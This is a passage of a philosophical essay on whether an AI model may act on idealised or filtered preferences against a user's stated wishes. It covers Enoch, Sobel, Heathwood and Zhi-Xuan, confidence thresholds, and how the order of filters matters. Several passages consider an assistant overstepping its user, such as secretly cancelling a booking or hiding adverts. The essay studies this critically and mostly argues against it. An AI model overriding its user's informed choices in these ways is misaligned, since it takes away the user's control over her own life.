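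The documents give clearer guidance for cases where the AI can still ask the user. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot to book her most painful dental work for Tuesdays. Under OpenAI's rule, the chatbot should point out that she will mind the pain when Tuesday comes. If she understands this and still wants Tuesday, it should book the appointment.

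## Whether a filtered preference may overrule an actual one

Under OpenAI's rule, Dana gets her painful Tuesday appointment if she understands the warning and still wants it. A system that followed Parfit's theory would book another day. Both systems may predict her pain equally well, but they differ in whether a preference that fails a filter still determines what happens to her. Dana could complain that she never asked the second system to serve an improved version of her. Its designers would need to explain why the filter's output counts for more than what she wants now.

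### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that many philosophers who use filters can't give this explanation. These philosophers think that things are good for a person because she desires them, but they count only the desires she would have if she were better informed or thought more clearly. Improving Dana's desires would make sense if they were supposed to track something independent of them, as the watch in Enoch's example tracks the time. But if things are good for her because she desires them, there is no independent fact for her desires to track.

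Sobel, who defends the philosophers Enoch criticises, describes the result as a dilemma. If a person's good depends on her desires, it is natural to count her actual desires, but these often give implausible results. Idealised desires give better results, but the obvious reason for using them assumes that her good doesn't depend on her desires.

Enoch also rejects the reply that idealising is justified because it gives the right verdicts, since many different theories could be built to give the same ones. Another reply is that people already trust a desire more once they have fully imagined its object. He thinks the best explanation of this is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value. He accepts that his argument does not affect philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

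Sobel answers that idealising does track independent facts, but these concern what an option is like, not how good it is. As in his ice cream tasting, correcting Dana's picture of an option shows whether she really wants it, which fits the idea that her good depends on what she wants. He also doubts that anyone chose full information to rig the verdicts, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

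Enoch thinks a good that depends on an idealised person's desires may be alien to the actual person. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask locals where to eat and don't feel alienated from a good restaurant just because they hadn't heard of it.

This seems a good answer for restaurants and for tripe, though it justifies only part of what most filters do. It supports showing Dana what her options are like, but gives no reason to discount a desire because of its origin, or to ask what she would want if she were more the person she wished she were. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't forecast accurately, and his earlier argument suggests that nobody can accurately forecast what Dana's life would be like inside and outside her faith.

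The dispute has continued with a rejoinder to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that desire-based theories do require idealisation, but not of the usual kind.

An evidential filter avoids the challenge, but its designers need to check it against some other account of what is good for Dana, and she can ask why that account should outrank her own.

### Irrational desires that still give reasons

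Giving up filters altogether seems to have a serious drawback. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticises the view that something is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, you can never be mistaken about morality, so there is no point in reflecting on it. Similarly, if whatever Dana wants is good for her, she can never be mistaken about what is good for her.

Hubin shows how someone could count only actual desires and still allow for mistakes. He thinks people usually want advice that combines their own basic desires with someone else's better information. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, has no proof. She has a reason to try given her beliefs, but none given the facts, because nothing she does could satisfy the desire. An adviser who knew this could tell her to stop without criticising what she wants.

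His main thesis is that a basic desire always gives some reason to act on it, as long as it is logically possible to satisfy, even if the person would be better off without it. An example is the desire to watch the late show that wrecks her other plans. Suppose watching tonight counts for +3, and the tiredness counts for −8 before a working day but only −1 before a holiday. The total is −5 before a working day and +2 before a holiday, so she should sometimes watch. If a filter deleted the desire as irrational, the totals would be −8 and −1, and she would never watch.

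This is a strong argument for outweighing harmful desires instead of deleting them. It is less convincing for someone who simply wants to suffer, since Hubin has to say that this person has some reason to arrange the suffering. He defends his view partly by saying it is plausible from the start, so critics need a theory that shows otherwise. But many people would find it more plausible that pointless agony gives nobody a reason to seek it.

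### Wanting and being attracted

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) also counts actual desires, including ones that are not autonomous, but he distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so she wants to do anything she does voluntarily. In what Heathwood calls the genuine-attraction sense, she wants something only if it appeals to her. He thinks only desires in the second sense affect well-being, and he uses the distinction to deal with four problems.

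The first objection involves ideals. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, but you say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, yet you never wish you had chosen differently. If satisfying your strongest preference is always best for you, giving the slice away was not a sacrifice. Heathwood replies that you were attracted to eating the slice and merely chose to give it away, so you did act against your own interest. If the thought of your friend enjoying it had appealed to you more, giving it away might have been best for you too.

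The second problem is compulsion. Parfit imagines giving someone a free lifetime supply of a drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong desire each morning for another dose. Satisfying thousands of these desires doesn't seem to improve the person's life. Heathwood's view also implies that it doesn't, as long as the drug never appeals to the person.

The third case is a smoker who spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes because he knows they cause cancer. He does what he most wants throughout, so a simple desire theory seems to imply that he had a good month. Heathwood would not count the smoker's desire to quit, because quitting is prudent but does not appeal to him in itself.

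Finally, Lois overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be if a dinosaur ate you. She forms a strong preference not to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she isn't. She is no better off than if she had never thought about it, and Heathwood can say that she has satisfied a preference without being attracted to anything.

Heathwood's approach also handles some of Dana's wants without idealising them. He suggests that a desire theorist can compare whole outcomes by how much desire satisfaction and frustration they contain. Drinking the bleach would frustrate many of her later desires. Agony on Tuesday would frustrate the intense desire she will have then for it to stop. So her present indifference doesn't make a Tuesday appointment good for her, and the theorist doesn't have to call that indifference irrational.

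The videos are a harder case. If Dana opens the app without enthusiasm, her choice to open it doesn't count. But if the recommender has made her love the videos, her attraction counts in full, because Heathwood doesn't exclude desires that other people or systems have implanted. The distinction is also hard to apply to behaviour because, as Heathwood notes, people's choices can differ from what attracts them. A system that learns mainly from choices would therefore learn the kind of desire he leaves out.

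### Knowing better is not enough

Even if Heathwood is right about the pizza, an assistant that could predict how much you would enjoy the last slice should not order it for you after you had given it away, because you are entitled to sacrifice your own interest for a friend. A theory of what is good for people therefore doesn't determine when a system may act against their choices.

The main objection to letting a filtered preference overrule an actual one is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's choices for her own good. This objection applies even when the filter is accurate. If Dana understands the risks of a mountain-climbing holiday and still wants to go, an assistant that secretly cancels her booking wrongs her, even if staying at home would have been better for her.

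Taking away the glass is much easier to defend. Dana wants water, so stopping her serves a desire she already has. The interference also lasts only a few seconds, after which she can look at the bottle and decide for herself. Interference becomes harder to justify the further the filter departs from her own aims, and the harder it is for her to discover and reverse the interference. By this standard, permanently hiding university advertisements because she lost interest in studying would be worse than grabbing the glass.

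Some influences are more acceptable than others, even though a system always influences people, since even a neutral list has to put something first. Ordering a list is more acceptable than cancelling Dana's booking because she can ignore the order but not the cancellation.

### Norms instead of preferences

Some critics conclude that AI should not aim at preferences at all, filtered or not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 argument that an AI should do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Since people disagree about morality, anyone who takes this approach has to look for principles that people can accept as fair, perhaps for different reasons. A believer and an atheist might agree that an assistant must not pressure Dana about her faith, the believer because faith is sacred and the atheist because people should make up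 their own minds.

Fair principles would also have to cover when a system may overrule people. Suppose you had to choose such a rule without knowing whose life you would be living. You would probably let an assistant take away a glass of bleach, since you might be the person about to drink it. You would be much less likely to let it steer people's religious beliefs, because it might wrongly class your deepest commitment as a mistake.

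Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate and agree on norms that fit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant would not presume to know exactly what someone wants, or assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values grow without manipulating her. It would also consider other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone and refuse to help.

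The same approach changes how an AI should combine many people's preferences. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers favours allowing it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how often researchers defend their choice of target. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. They argue that this economic framework treats values as individual, static and measurable, and neglects how people learn and practise them in particular societies.

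The sample probably exaggerates the dominance of preferences somewhat, because it consists of papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works, most of which are about training models on human feedback. Some judgements were also difficult. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, but only 53 per cent of the time on whether it described values as "thick" (rooted in a social context) or "thin". Still, the review makes a good case that many researchers have adopted preferences as a target without arguing for that choice.

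Kanwal and Tran doubt that target for a further reason, which is that a system can also satisfy people's preferences by changing them.

A defender of preferences can reply that if the people affected by a system negotiate its norms, they will presumably argue for the norms they prefer. Some of those preferences will rest on false beliefs or prejudice, so the question of whether to filter them arises again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues even suggest that one justification for the copyright veto is that everyone would prefer it on reflection, which applies a deliberative filter.

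The defender can add that a good assistant still has to know what its user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and would keep preferences as evidence. But a norm of respecting Dana's values doesn't settle whether her loss of interest in studying reflects those values or is only a reaction to the university's refusal, and the assistant must decide which it is.

Both sides seem partly right. Role-specific norms can't replace a theory of which preferences count, but they are better than such a theory for deciding what an assistant may do when it doubts a preference. A human assistant who suspects that the boss is making a mistake usually mentions it rather than quietly doing something else.

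### How confident a system should be

Suppose overruling Dana gains her 10 if the filter is right and costs her 30 if it is wrong, compared with doing as she asks. If p is the probability that the filter is right, overruling her is worthwhile on average only if

10p − 30(1 − p) > 0

This requires p to be above 75 per cent. In general, if the gain is G and the loss is L, the threshold is L / (G + L). For Dana's glass, where G is 100 and L is 1, the threshold is about 1 per cent, as before.

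The probability has to cover every way the filter could go wrong. A system might be 90 per cent confident that its theory of authoritative preferences is correct and, assuming it is, 80 per cent confident that it has applied the theory correctly to Dana. If it can rely on its verdict only when both are true, its overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. That is too low to overrule her, although either figure alone would have been high enough.

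Dana may also mind the interference itself. If it leaves her worse off by 4 whether or not the filter is right, the gain falls to 6, the loss rises to 34 and the threshold becomes 85 per cent.

The system usually has options besides overruling her or doing as she asks, the only two the calculation has covered so far. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident in the filter, and leave out the extra loss of 4. A warning loses 1 because it irritates her, and it changes her mind 60 per cent of the time if the filter is right and 10 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Asking about her reasons also loses 1, and nine times out of ten her answer correctly shows whether the filter is right. The system then acts on her answer. Keeping her options open, perhaps by making a refundable booking, gains 4 if the filter is right and loses 1 if it is wrong.

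| Response | Filter right | Filter wrong | Average at 80 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do as she asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrule her | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Warn her | 5 | −4 | 3.2 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 8 | −4 | 5.6 |
| Keep her options open | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Overruling her is better than doing as she asks but worse than every other response. With these numbers, the system would have to be about 93 per cent confident for overruling her to be better than asking her. So a system that can talk to its user should rarely overrule her just because it has passed the simple threshold.

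The best response depends on what is wrong with the preference. A warning suits a preference based on a false belief, such as the smoker's that cigarettes hardly affect her health. Asking is useful when the system may have misread the person, as it probably has if it concludes that she wants a saucer of mud for no reason. Asking works less well for the videos, because the recommender may have shaped her answer. If she recognised the problem only 40 per cent of the time when the filter was right, the average value of asking would fall from 5.6 to 1.6. The system would then do better to keep her options open, for example by offering her a month with an unpersonalised feed.

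Keeping options open also makes sense when she loses interest in studying. The assistant could save a draft application before the deadline, which would do little harm if she really has lost interest. But this approach can't help when the options exclude each other and time is short. If she is already lifting the glass, the assistant should stop her first and explain afterwards.

If a company applied the same filter to a million people at exactly 75 per cent confidence, it could expect 750,000 of them to gain 10 each and 250,000 to lose 30 each. The gains and losses cancel out, but they fall on different people, none of whom agreed to the exchange. Someone who thinks people have a right to run their own lives will also say that no level of confidence is enough once Dana has understood the warning and refused. This is a good reason to treat meeting the threshold as necessary but not sufficient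 for overruling people.

### When the order of the filters matters

If a designer tries to gain confidence by combining several filters and acting only on preferences that pass them all, the result can depend on which filter is applied first.

Suppose Dana loves long meals with her friends. Without her noticing its influence, an advert for a meal-replacement drink then makes her want to stop wanting these meals. The system has a genetic filter that removes desires planted by advertising, and a deliberative filter that removes any desire she would reject on considering it in light of her other desires.

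If the genetic filter runs first, it removes the planted wish. When the deliberative filter runs next, nothing counts against her desire for long meals, so that desire survives.

If the deliberative filter runs first, it removes Dana's desire for long meals, because she would reject that desire while she still has the planted wish not to have it. The genetic filter then removes the wish because it came from the advert. The advert has still eliminated her desire for long meals, even though the system eventually detected its influence.

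Running both filters on the original list and keeping only what passes both again leaves nothing, because the deliberative filter rejects the meals and the genetic filter rejects the wish. A better method is to record why each desire was removed. Once the genetic filter has discredited the wish, the system can restore the meals, since the wish was its only reason for removing them.

The designers could instead always run the genetic filter first, but that would sometimes remove too much. Dana might learn exactly how the advert influenced her, think about it for a month and decide that she really would rather spend her evenings doing something else. Her wish would then have support that didn't come from the advert, but a genetic filter that looked only at the wish's origin would have removed it before she could reflect.

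So when different orders give different results, the system has a good reason not to use either result to overrule Dana. It could tell her about the advert and ask whether she still wants to stop wanting long meals. Until she answers, it should leave Friday's dinner in her calendar.
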